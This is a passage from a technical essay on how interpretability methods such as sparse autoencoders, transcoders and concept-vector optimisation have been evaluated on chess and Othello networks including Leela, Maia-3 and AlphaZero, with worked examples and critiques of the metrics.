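where the precision $P$ is the share of the feature's activations in which the property holds, and the recall $R$ is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is on.

Suppose 1,000 positions include 100 where the player has a knight on f3. Feature A is on in 60 positions, and 57 of them have the knight. Its precision is 0.95, its recall is 0.57 and its F1 is 0.71. Feature B is on in 40 other positions, of which 38 have the knight, so its precision is also 0.95, its recall is 0.38 and its F1 is 0.54. Coverage uses only the best feature for each property, so "knight on f3" contributes 0.71. The score is the average over the whole set of properties $\mathcal{G}$:

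$$\mathrm{Cov}_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Karvonen and colleagues try ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 and report the best result.

The second metric, board reconstruction, scores features in combination. Using 1,000 games, the researchers label each feature with every property it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 new games, they predict that a property holds whenever any feature with that label is on. In the example, A and B both get the label "knight on f3". Between them they are on in 100 positions and correct in 95, so their combined F1 is 0.95, far higher than either achieves alone. The published score calculates F1 for each whole board and averages it over all boards. If a board has 20 pieces and the dictionary predicts 18, 17 of them correctly, the F1 for that board is 2 × 17 / (18 + 20), or about 0.89.

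Empty squares and chess pieces on their starting squares don't count, because early in a game the length of the transcript is enough to guess where most pieces are. An SAE on layer 1, where probes find very little board information, scored 0.52 for reconstruction with pieces on their starting squares included and 0.01 without them.

### What the SAEs recovered

These are the best scores for piece and disc positions:

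| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random-weights control shows that the SAEs pick up something the models learned in training, but the probes show that the SAEs also miss information that is easy to extract with labels. The chess figures may be slightly too high, since a separate breakdown by concept in the same paper gives 0.41 for coverage of piece positions and 0.67 for reconstruction. The Othello coverage score of 0.52 is better than it looks, because the maximum is 0.667. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the calculation divides by 192 properties, although the 64 for empty squares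 cannot add to the score.

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many features respond to configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature is precise about both pieces but is off whenever one of them is missing. The metric can't show whether this is a fault. The network may itself represent common configurations, in which case a faithful dictionary should score well below 1. Or the SAE may have merged directions that the network keeps separate, as in absorption.

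The results for individual concepts are more informative, especially next to the random-weights control:

| Property of the player to move | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Has the bishop pair | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
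| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The en passant feature is the most convincing. The opportunity is rare and never marked in the transcript, and the control finds almost nothing. The perfect score for check is less impressive, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign just before the point where the researchers read the activation.

For the queen and the bishop pair, an SAE on a random network scores nearly as high as one on the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to correlations with the move number and with patterns in the notation. The F1 of 0.54 for "can give check" probably means very little too, since a feature that is always on would score 0.52 for a property that holds in 35% of positions.

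A low score may not mean that the dictionary failed. The probes fall below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 concepts in the breakdown, including forks and pins, so the network may not represent these concepts as directions, or at all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a low score counts against a dictionary only if the model represents the property, and a high score counts in its favour only if the surface form of the input doesn't give the answer away. Unfortunately, the test is least informative about forks and pins, which are much closer to what chess players mean by knowledge than the location of a knight is.

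### p-annealing and the choice of SAE

Karvonen and colleagues also wanted a better way to train SAEs. The usual L1 penalty charges the same for one feature of strength 2 as for two features of strength 1. Their method, p-annealing, replaces it with

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p_s}$$

where $s$ is the training step and the exponent $p_s$ falls from 1 to 0.2. At $p = 0.2$, before multiplying by $\lambda_s$, the single feature costs $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$ and the pair costs 2, so the penalty now favours using fewer features. Starting with a low exponent would make training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The method therefore keeps $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowers it gradually, adjusting $\lambda_s$ so that the overall strength of the penalty stays about the same.

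The study compares standard and gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. A gated SAE computes separately which features are on and how strong they are. Karvonen and colleagues plot the scores by type but do not list them. They report that p-annealing consistently improved the coverage of standard SAEs and brought them roughly level with gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per pass. Gated SAEs sometimes preserved the model's predictions better. Dictionaries with 8,192 features also scored better on the metrics than those with 4,096, a difference that reconstruction error and sparsity did not show.

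Later researchers disagree about how well the metrics separate SAE types. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant difference on the chess model between Matryoshka SAEs and the ReLU, p-annealed, gated and TopK types, except that Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse with more than 150 active features. On Othello, Cao and colleagues found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94 across eight types of SAE with similar numbers of active features. But five of those SAEs came from the original study, and Cao and colleagues trained the other three on activations scaled differently, so the scores are not a fair ranking of the types. The tests so far give researchers little reason to choose one type over another for a chess network.

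### Layers and rules in Othello models

Most of the later work uses Othello, which has simpler rules. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on all eight layers of an Othello model. In layer 1, the features that best predicted the state of a square concentrated on corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, the central squares, which change colour often, became more prominent. This pattern held across ten random seeds. Linear probes grew more accurate with depth but showed no such structure, and they conclude that SAEs give the clearer picture. I don't think the two results are directly comparable, because the SAE maps count features that predict a square well, whereas the probe maps count neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to the probe's.

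Du and colleagues also looked for features that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it. They found the most in layers 2 to 4. The best in layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.95, which is the probability that the feature is stronger in a random position where the disc is stable than in one where it isn't. But that score was for a corner, where discs are always stable, so the feature may only detect that the corner is occupied. Du and colleagues suggest that their stability features may be combinations of simpler edge and corner features. The results also varied between seeds.

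Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied the model's own neurons without using an SAE. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no tests, to predict the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that move flipped. Following the branches that lead to high activation gives a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine". In layer 5, trees at most four tests deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

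They then tested whether the rules describe what the neurons do. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal (the targeted cases) with positions where only the other did (the controls). With the 12 squares next to the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the targeted cases and 7.9% of the controls. The average fall in probability was only twice as large in the targeted cases (0.062) as in the controls (0.031). So the rules identify neurons that matter for a particular pattern, but in most cases the model still had other ways to recognise the move.

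Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at UCLA, applied decision trees to learned features. The model plays on a 6×6 board and has six layers. Zhang trained a transcoder and an SAE for each layer, then tried to predict when each feature was on from about 700 yes/no descriptions of the game. The table gives the share of features that a tree matched at two levels of F1, with the shares above 0.90 calculated from Zhang's counts:

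| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | SAE, F1 > 0.99 | SAE, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Near-perfect matches become rare in the deeper layers. The number of matches at the looser threshold does not decline steadily, although Zhang notes that many of the matches in layer 5 need trees too complicated for a person to understand.

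The 58.1% is 150 of the 258 features that were on often enough to analyse, out of 543 in that layer that were active at all. Many of the rules are very simple, such as "nobody has played on square 27 yet", which the model can read directly from its input. Zhang fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of positions where the feature was on and off. In such a sample, a rule that catches every position where the feature is on, and wrongly includes 1% of those where it is off, has a precision of 0.99. If the feature is on in only 1% of actual positions, the same rule has a precision of about 0.50. The scores could therefore be lower on ordinary games.

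Zhang's interventions provide stronger evidence for individual features. In one, Zhang swapped the strengths of two layer-0 features, "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The probability of the move that would be legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. All six experiments used a single game, so they show that some features work as described but not how common such features are.

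### Finding a feature without its label

The SAEs learned without labels, so the en passant feature is evidence that a dictionary can isolate a rare concept that nobody specified. But Karvonen and colleagues found the feature by comparing thousands of features with a program that detects en passant. Without such a program, someone would have to look through the features and recognise an unfamiliar idea, which is much harder than the task these tests measure.

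The metrics also don't count any feature that matches nothing on the list. Two dictionaries could have the same coverage even if the unmatched features were valuable unknown concepts in one and noise in the other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on what researchers thought to include.

In Zhang's study, for 13% of transcoder features and 20% of SAE features, neither a single tree nor a collection of 100 trees reached an F1 of 0.90. Zhang blames the list of descriptions, arguing that the sparse models must be faithful to the network because they barely change the accuracy of its predictions. That doesn't follow, since SAEs also reconstructed synthetic data well with the wrong features. The unexplained features would include any unknown concepts along with any errors in the dictionary.

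The same test has a further problem when applied to AlphaZero or Leela, because those networks receive the board as input. Finding "knight on f3" inside them would prove almost nothing. A useful answer key would have to contain things the network must compute, such as pins, forks and threats. Rule-based checks of Leela's features rely on concepts of this kind.

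## Features found in Leela Chess Zero and Maia

Leela's BT4 network is a far stronger player than the small models in those tests. Lin and colleagues report that it beat a player rated above 2100 five games to nil without search, and that it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. A dictionary learned from BT4 could therefore contain ideas that most players don't have. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, had already trained SAEs on Leela to find features that separate good continuations from bad ones, and sorted them into a taxonomy. Lin and colleagues went further by covering every attention and MLP layer.

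The 30 sparse models have 16,384 features each, or 491,520 in total. Examining every feature for one minute would take 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Everything known about what these features mean therefore comes from a small selection.

The sparse models are also imperfect copies of the layers they replace. The average error in every layer was less than 30% of the average size of the output, but the explained variance was less impressive, falling to not much above 0.6 in places. The two measures probably differ because much of a layer's output is the same on every square, and a constant term can reproduce that part without using any features.

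### Reading a feature from the board

To find out what a feature responds to, Lin and colleagues searched a further 100 million squares for the ones where the feature was strongest. Their interface colours these squares red on a diagram of the position. If a feature's strongest squares all hold a knight belonging to the player who is not on move, the natural label is "opponent's knight".

Lorsa features are easier to read because the interface also draws arrows to the squares that contributed most to the activation. For example, one Lorsa feature in layer 5 (of layers 0 to 14) is active on the squares that the player's own knight can reach, and its arrows lead back to the knight. Without the arrows, a viewer would see up to eight scattered squares and have to guess what connects them.

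### Ratings by three players

Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, independently scored a mixture of transcoder features, Lorsa features and ordinary MLP neurons. The comparison was blind. They gave each item a score from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activations were and another for how complex the pattern seemed. These are the averages:

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
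| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players saw the Lorsa features without their arrows, because the arrows would have revealed the feature type. They might have rated these features higher with the arrows.

The large gap between transcoder features and neurons is good evidence that the sparse models separate patterns that the neurons mix together. But neurons are a weak baseline. If the network uses superposition, its neurons should respond to unrelated patterns, so almost any reasonable dictionary should score higher. Lin and colleagues also don't report how many features the three players scored or how closely they agreed. The consistency score measures only whether a feature's examples resemble each other, so a feature could score 5 even if every player was wrong about what the examples share.

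### Testing the labels with rules

For some features, Lin and colleagues turned the label into a rule that a program can check. For example, the rule for "opponent's knight" marks every square that holds one. They measured precision and recall, as Karvonen and colleagues did, but over squares instead of whole positions. They counted a feature as active when it exceeded 10% of its maximum strength.

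The published catalogue has 21 features. Eight of them show the range:

| Label | Type and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square the player's knight can reach | Lorsa, 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Queen exchange | Transcoder, 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook could give mate | Transcoder, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
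| Player's rook or queen lost to a check | Transcoder, 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square from which the opponent's rook or queen may soon give check | Lorsa, 8 | 98.3% | 39.5% |

Leela receives the positions of the knights as input, so the perfect score in the first row mainly confirms that the method works. The pawn-capture feature is more informative because the network has to combine a pawn's location with that of an enemy piece on an adjacent file to compute it. The label fits both when this feature fires and when it doesn't.

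The fit is looser for queen exchanges. About a quarter of the feature's activations occur outside exchanges, and it fails to activate on half of all exchanges. This may be partly because a yes/no rule is too crude. Lin and colleagues found another queen-exchange feature in layer 10, and its strength across 1,000 activations had a correlation of 0.52 with whether the player's own queen was protected. Protection matters a great deal in an exchange, but the label "queen exchange" doesn't capture this.

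The tests don't fully support the labels of the tactical features. In the row about giving mate, the rule only tests whether the queen or rook could give check on that square, which is much more common than mate. The feature in the last row has the highest precision of the six tactical features in the catalogue, but many squares near a king would satisfy its rule, which only requires that an opponent's rook or queen could get there within two moves and check the king, even with up to two pieces in the way.

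A feature's precision is hard to interpret without knowing how often the pattern occurs. Another Lorsa feature is active only on squares of the same colour as the player's king. Half the board fits that rule, so a feature that fired at random would have a precision of 50%. Squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate are rare. If they made up one square in 2,000, a random feature would have a precision of 0.05%. The real feature's 67.0% is therefore a strong association, even though a third of its activations don't fit the label.

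Lin and colleagues argue that consistently high precision, particularly for rare tactical patterns, shows that their interpretations are valid. Their figures support this much better for the simple features than for the tactical ones. Five of the six tactical features have a precision between 64.5% and 83.5%, and elsewhere they acknowledge values of about 70%. They attribute this to the test counting weak activations on irrelevant squares as errors. That could also explain why players found this type of feature so consistent despite the many errors, if they judged only the strongest examples. Reporting precision separately for weak and strong activations would show whether this explanation is right.

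The catalogue has at least one error. A Lorsa feature in layer 0 is labelled as the squares an opponent's rook defends along its row, but the rule printed beside the label refers to the opponent's knight. This is probably a misprint, since knights don't defend along rows. The error matters because Lin and colleagues rely on this feature in their main case study, a position where Leela gives another move a higher probability than an immediate checkmate.

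### Features that miss most cases

The mate-threat feature has 10.0% recall and 67.0% precision. In a sample with 1,000 squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate, it would be active on 100 of those squares and on about 49 others.

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mostly to feature splitting. In their account, the dictionary divides mate threats among many narrow features, perhaps one for threats beside a castled king and another for threats along the back rank, so no single feature covers every case the label includes. Absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of the cases, would also lower recall.

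Alternatively, the label may be wrong. The mate-threat feature belongs to the second of 15 layers, which seems early for the network to have computed that the king has no escape and that nothing can block the check or capture the queen. The feature may respond to something simpler, such as a supported square next to the king that the enemy queen can reach. Such squares are often mating squares, so the label would look right in the clearest examples.

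Precision helps to distinguish these explanations. A feature that is one narrow piece of the named concept should still fire only on examples of that concept, as the king-colour feature does despite its low recall. When precision and recall are both low, splitting alone doesn't explain both. Either the weak activations are noise or the label describes something that only overlaps with the real pattern.

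There are two fairly simple ways to check. One is to find other features that fire on the 900 missed squares and see whether together they cover the concept, much as Karvonen and colleagues did in their board reconstruction test. The other is to write a narrower rule, such as "supported square next to the king", which would be the better label if it raised both precision and recall. Lin and colleagues score each feature against a single rule, and say it is still difficult to write rules that match the true distribution of activations.

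The recall figures may be too high. Lin and colleagues calculate precision and recall from samples of up to 1,000 activations per feature. If they sampled only boards on which the feature fired somewhere, they left out every board where the pattern occurs but the feature does not fire, and including those boards would lower the recall.

### The cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on layers 3 and 4 of an earlier version of Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. That version has eight layers, numbered from 0. They chose these two partly to save computation and partly because they seemed the most interpretable in a preliminary look, so the results may make the network as a whole seem more interpretable than it is. They trained the transcoder on a month of blitz games from Lichess.

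The transcoder limits the number of active features with a penalty of its own. A feature with strength $a$ costs

$$\tanh(c\,\pi\,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the average length of the feature's output directions and $c$ is a constant. The cost levels off as a feature gets stronger, so this penalty, like p-annealing, favours using fewer features. With $c\pi = 1$, one feature of strength 2 costs 0.96, while two features of strength 1 cost 1.52 between them.

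Monroe and colleagues report 8,192 features, eight times the 1,024 numbers that Maia-3 keeps for each square. Their formulas give each layer its own encoder, so the total over two layers may be 16,384. The reported reconstruction error is 1.6%. Because they rescaled the outputs before training, this is roughly equivalent to an explained variance of 0.98, much better than the worst of Leela's sparse models. But if the reported sparsity of 0.90 means that 90% of the features are off on a typical square, about 820 are on, compared with 30 in each of Leela's sparse models. Having so many active features makes reconstruction easier and could make the individual features less distinct.

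As in Leela, every activation belongs to a square. Monroe and colleagues found that some features made little sense from their top-activating positions alone, but became clear once they could see which square was active. For example, a feature might be labelled "vacant square adjacent to a rook in the corner". That would be hard to work out from the positions alone, because they have little else in common. Activations in Maia-2 can't be matched to squares in this way, because its tokens don't correspond to squares. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs on an average over all of Maia-2's tokens, so their features describe the position as a whole.

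Because there were too many features to show, Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 in each layer. The order is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample and gives a much better idea of a typical feature than a catalogue of selected ones. The printed captions cover 38 of the 40. Six are "not interpretable", one is "not fully interpretable", and the other 31, or 82%, have a description. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be from 67% to 91%. More features have descriptions in layer 3 (18 of 20) than in layer 4 (13 of 18).

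Several descriptions are impressively specific:

- an enemy knight or bishop on the edge of the board, pinned to a rook
- an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank
- a square to which a pawn can advance to attack an enemy bishop
- a square on b3, b6, f3 or f6 in the opening that no pawn supports

Other features suggest that the dictionary has not separated the network's concepts cleanly. One marks "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", and another marks either queenside castling or tension between pawns on f6 and g7. Two features in layer 3 have nearly the same description, a square that pawns of both sides control. Either they are duplicates, or they differ in a way the annotators didn't notice. The paper says that many features correspond to tactical motifs such as forks and pins, but of the 38 captions, two describe pins and none describes a fork.

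Monroe and colleagues didn't test the captions with rules, ask independent players to rate the features, or change any feature to see whether Maia-3's predictions changed. They call their interpretability results preliminary. The captions are best taken as reasonable first guesses, and the 82% as the share of features for which someone could think of a description.

### From a name to a concept

Experiments on the smallest version of Maia-3 show that a convincing name can be wrong. They concern an attention head rather than a dictionary feature, but the reasoning is the same. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, David Litman looked for the part of the network that handles knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The evidence pointed to a single head in layer 5. Litman's *One attention head carries knight forks* reports that removing this head lowered the score of the forking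 move by 2.78, while removing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.14. The score is a logit, so a drop of 2.78 would cut the odds of the move by a factor of about 16 if nothing else changed.

*Fork around and find out part 3* describes how Litman tested the head on specially constructed positions and found that it graded knight moves in general by how threatening they were. The earlier fork positions had all come from games in which someone played the fork. The head's main effect was to suppress pointless knight moves. It could be mistaken for a fork detector by a researcher who looked only at forks, because forks are very threatening knight moves.

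The same mistake is easy to make with a dictionary feature, and a player who sees only the strongest examples has less evidence than Litman had at first. The examples show what turns a feature on, but not how later layers use it. They might use a "knight attack" feature as evidence for a move, as evidence against it or to assess the safety of a king. Lin and colleagues investigate this for some of Leela's features by changing them and observing the output, so the evidence for those labels goes beyond precision and recall.

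The network may also not have a single feature for a concept that players treat as one thing. In part 2, Litman concluded that Maia-3 mostly assembles a knight fork from a check and an attack on the queen. Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, and a later paper, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), measured how far the computation behind a move shifted towards deeper layers when the rating rose from 700 to 2500. The shift was 0.86 layers for knight forks, 0.40 for knight moves that only gave check, and 0.34 for knight moves that only attacked the queen. The fork's shift exceeds the sum of the other two, which is consistent with Maia-3 computing something for a fork beyond the check and the attack on the queen, though a difference in depth is rather indirect evidence. Litman suggests that transcoders would help resolve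 the question.

For finding knowledge that people lack, the selection of features is a bigger problem than the occasional wrong name. Lin and colleagues chose features they could interpret and then wrote rules for them in terms of pieces, attacks, checks and exchanges, so their catalogue could not have included a feature with no human name. In Othello, Zhang tried to fit a rule to every feature that was active often enough, which gives an idea of how many can't be explained by such rules. Nobody has published a similar figure for BT4.

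The catalogue also has few features from the layers where unfamiliar concepts might be more common. It contains nothing from layers 9 to 12, and the four features from the last layer track the network's own outputs, such as the destination square of its chosen move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess transformer, with 270 million parameters. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. This is a reason to look more closely at the layers missing from the catalogue, although the result may not apply to Leela, and the deeper layers may store familiar concepts in a less accessible form.

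Automatic labelling would let researchers examine far more features, but it has not worked well so far. Lin and colleagues gave language models the board position, the active squares and, for Lorsa features, the squares that contributed most, but the models still struggled to produce reliable descriptions. Human annotators have limits too, because BT4 beats players as strong as those who rated its features. In one position, the network found a knight sacrifice that was the only way to keep White's advantage, and Lin and colleagues remark that their strongest annotator might have missed it.

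Nobody would probably be able to interpret a feature for an unfamiliar idea, so it would be grouped with the dense features and the errors of the sparse model. The players' ratings offer one way to tell them apart, because a player can see that examples belong together without being able to say why. Features that score high for consistency but have no agreed description would be good candidates for closer study. Lin and colleagues publish only the average scores, so it is unclear whether they found any.

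## Concepts drawn from the choice between lines in the search tree

Dictionary learning finds patterns that recur in a network's activations, but many of them may have little to do with which move the program plays. Researchers can instead start from the program's choice of move and look for concepts that explain it, without having to name those concepts first. By the time AlphaZero moves, its search has examined many continuations and selected one, so each position provides a better line to compare with several worse ones. If the network represents a concept that explains the choice, its activations along the better line should differ from those along the worse lines in the direction of that concept.

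Schut and colleagues built their method for AlphaZero on this idea. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. White can capture on h5 with a rook and attack a weakened king, as most players would. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep the advantage. The method looks for features in the network's internal representation that are more present in the positions after the queen move than in those after the capture.

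### From a preference to a vector

The chosen rollout is the sequence of positions that AlphaZero expects if both sides play well. A worse rollout is another path through the tree, with a lower value or fewer visits from the search. Write $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ for the activation at depth $t$ of the chosen rollout and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ for the activation at the same depth of the worse one, both taken at the same layer. The concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the solution of

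$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the rollout. The L1 norm now adds up absolute values, since entries can be negative. As in an SAE, keeping it small leaves most of them at zero, which is how Schut and colleagues leave out whatever a concept doesn't need. If a concept concerns only the player carrying out the plan, they apply the inequality to every second position.

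The problem is convex, so a solver can reliably find the smallest possible norm. SAE training offers no such guarantee.

Taken literally, though, the problem has the useless solution $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{0}$, which satisfies every inequality, because 0 ≥ 0, and has the smallest possible norm. To rule this out, the left side must exceed the right by some margin, which neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal version states. The example below uses a margin of 1. The exact number matters little, since a margin of 2 would only double the length of the vector.

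### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The first tracks how active White's pieces are, and the second tracks how much space White controls. To keep things short, compare only one position from each line. The chosen line leads to the activation (2, 2) and a worse line leads to (1, 1), so the inequality is

$$v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$$

The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all satisfy the constraint and have an L1 norm of 1, so we can't tell from the comparison whether AlphaZero chose the line for its activity, its space or both.

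If we add a second worse line, which leads to (1, 3), its inequality is $v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$, and the only vector of norm 1 that satisfies both inequalities is (1, 0). AlphaZero did not choose this line even though it has more space, which leaves activity as the explanation for its choice.

This is why Schut and colleagues compare the chosen rollout with several worse ones. Some leave it at the starting position, and others leave it one or more moves later. If $\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^-$ is the activation at depth $t$ of the worse line that starts at depth $j$, the full problem is

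$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

The usual setting is $\tilde{T} = T - 5$. In a rollout of ten positions, the last worse line therefore starts at depth five, which leaves enough moves for the two plans to diverge.

The extra lines rule out many vectors that would fit by accident. Schut and colleagues also hope that the extra lines make a vector less likely to mix several concepts, but that depends on why AlphaZero rejected each line. Suppose the two worse lines lead to (1, 2) and (2, 1), where one has less activity and the other has less space. The inequalities are $v_1 \ge 1$ and $v_2 \ge 1$, and the answer is (1, 1), which blends both concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they look for a single concept behind each plan and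 that a plan may have more than one.

### Active, prophylactic and arbitrary choices

Schut and colleagues distinguish three cases in which AlphaZero chooses one line over another. In active planning, the chosen line increases something, such as the activity of the pieces, so the concept should score higher in that line than in the rejected one. In prophylactic planning, the chosen line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, so the concept should score lower there. In the third case, the lines are about equally good and the choice between them is arbitrary.

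The first two cases are closely related, because reversing the inequalities changes only the sign of the solution. In the example with activity and space, reversing both inequalities gives (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0). The calculation therefore can't distinguish a plan that seeks active pieces from one that avoids passive pieces, so a person has to decide which description fits.

Arbitrary choices between lines can distort the result. Suppose a third line leads to (3, 2), and AlphaZero rates it almost exactly as highly as the chosen one. Treating it as worse adds the inequality $-v_1 \ge 1$, which contradicts the requirement that $v_1 \ge 1$, so the problem no longer has a solution. In a real layer, with thousands of neurons, the solver would probably still find a vector, but fitting a preference that AlphaZero barely has would distort it. Schut and colleagues therefore drop pairs of lines with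 similar values and visit counts. The preprint's thresholds are a gap of 0.20 in value and 10% in visits.

### Why a solution proves little

Layer 19 of AlphaZero, one of the two layers where Schut and colleagues search for new concepts, has 16,384 neurons. A rollout of ten positions, with one worse line starting at each depth from zero to five, gives fewer than 60 inequalities. With so many vector entries to adjust and so few inequalities to satisfy, some vector will nearly always fit. One would usually fit even if the line labelled better had been chosen at random.

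To test whether a candidate vector also explains choices in other positions, Schut and colleagues run the search on further positions and keep those where the chosen line again scores higher than a worse one at every depth. These positions are the concept's prototypes. Some will still match by chance, particularly when the lines are short or their successive positions are very similar.

Schut and colleagues expect that some of their vectors apply only to the position they came from, and that some or many others represent familiar concepts. They then filter the vectors for teachability and novelty. So the optimisation is best seen as a low-compute way to generate candidates, most of which need not be useful.

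The inequalities also work badly for plans whose benefit comes only at the end, because they require the chosen line to score higher from the first position onwards. For instance, a player might give up space for several moves to gain more of it later. The method can find "space" in such a plan only if the network's early activations already reflect the later gain, which is possible but not guaranteed.

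### Validation on labelled concepts

To check that the optimisation finds sensible directions, Schut and colleagues tried it on concepts that people had already labelled. They used the presence of particular pieces, the terms of Stockfish's evaluation function, and the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions for testing chess engines that groups them by theme, such as knight outposts. They fitted vectors to one part of the data and counted how often the inequalities held on the rest. These are the results for layer 19:

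| Labelled concepts | Inequalities that held on test cases |
|---|---|
| Pieces | 99% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 92% |
| Stockfish concepts | 76% |

The result for pieces was the easiest to achieve, because AlphaZero receives their positions as input, but it shows that the solver works. About ten examples were often enough to find the vector for a piece, whereas McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 games for their probes. This difference matters because a method that has to extract a concept from one position and its search tree must work with far less data.

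If each test case is a single comparison between two positions, a random vector would pass half the time, so 76% is about midway between guessing and a perfect score. The method may not be the only cause of the shortfall, since McGrath and colleagues also found that some Stockfish concepts never became readable with a linear probe.

The 92% figure is somewhat uncertain because a more detailed table in the preprint gives an average of about 99% for the Strategic Test Suite. The main text also describes an 80/20 split between training and test data, while the appendix describes 90/10. Both 92% and 99% are high, so the discrepancy doesn't change the overall conclusion.

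A bigger concern is that the validation differs from the discovery task. In the labelled data, people have grouped different positions that share a concept. In discovery, all the inequalities for a vector come from one position's tree, where neighbouring positions differ by a single move and most of the pieces never move. The validation shows that the optimisation can recover a direction when its examples share a concept, but not that AlphaZero's preference in a given position rests on any one concept. Schut and colleagues look for further evidence by amplifying concept vectors inside the network and testing whether grandmasters can learn from the prototypes.

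### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Yoann Poupart combined dictionary learning with the comparison between lines, using one of Leela's older convolutional networks. Poupart took 200,000 positions for training and 20,000 for testing from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, leaving out the openings. Poupart then generated better and worse continuations from each position.

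An ordinary SAE reads the activation for one position. The contrastive version reads two at a time, the activation of the starting position $s_0$ and that of a position $t$ moves later. Every starting position gives a pair of inputs,

$$\mathbf{h}^+ = [\mathbf{h}(s_0);\ \mathbf{h}(s_t^+)], \qquad \mathbf{h}^- = [\mathbf{h}(s_0);\ \mathbf{h}(s_t^-)]$$

where the semicolon means that one list of numbers follows the other. The two inputs have the starting position in common and differ in what happened afterwards.

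Poupart splits the dictionary in the same way. Shared features, with strengths $\mathbf{c}$, should describe the starting position. Differentiating features, with strengths $\mathbf{d}$, should describe what is particular to one line. An extra loss enforces the division:

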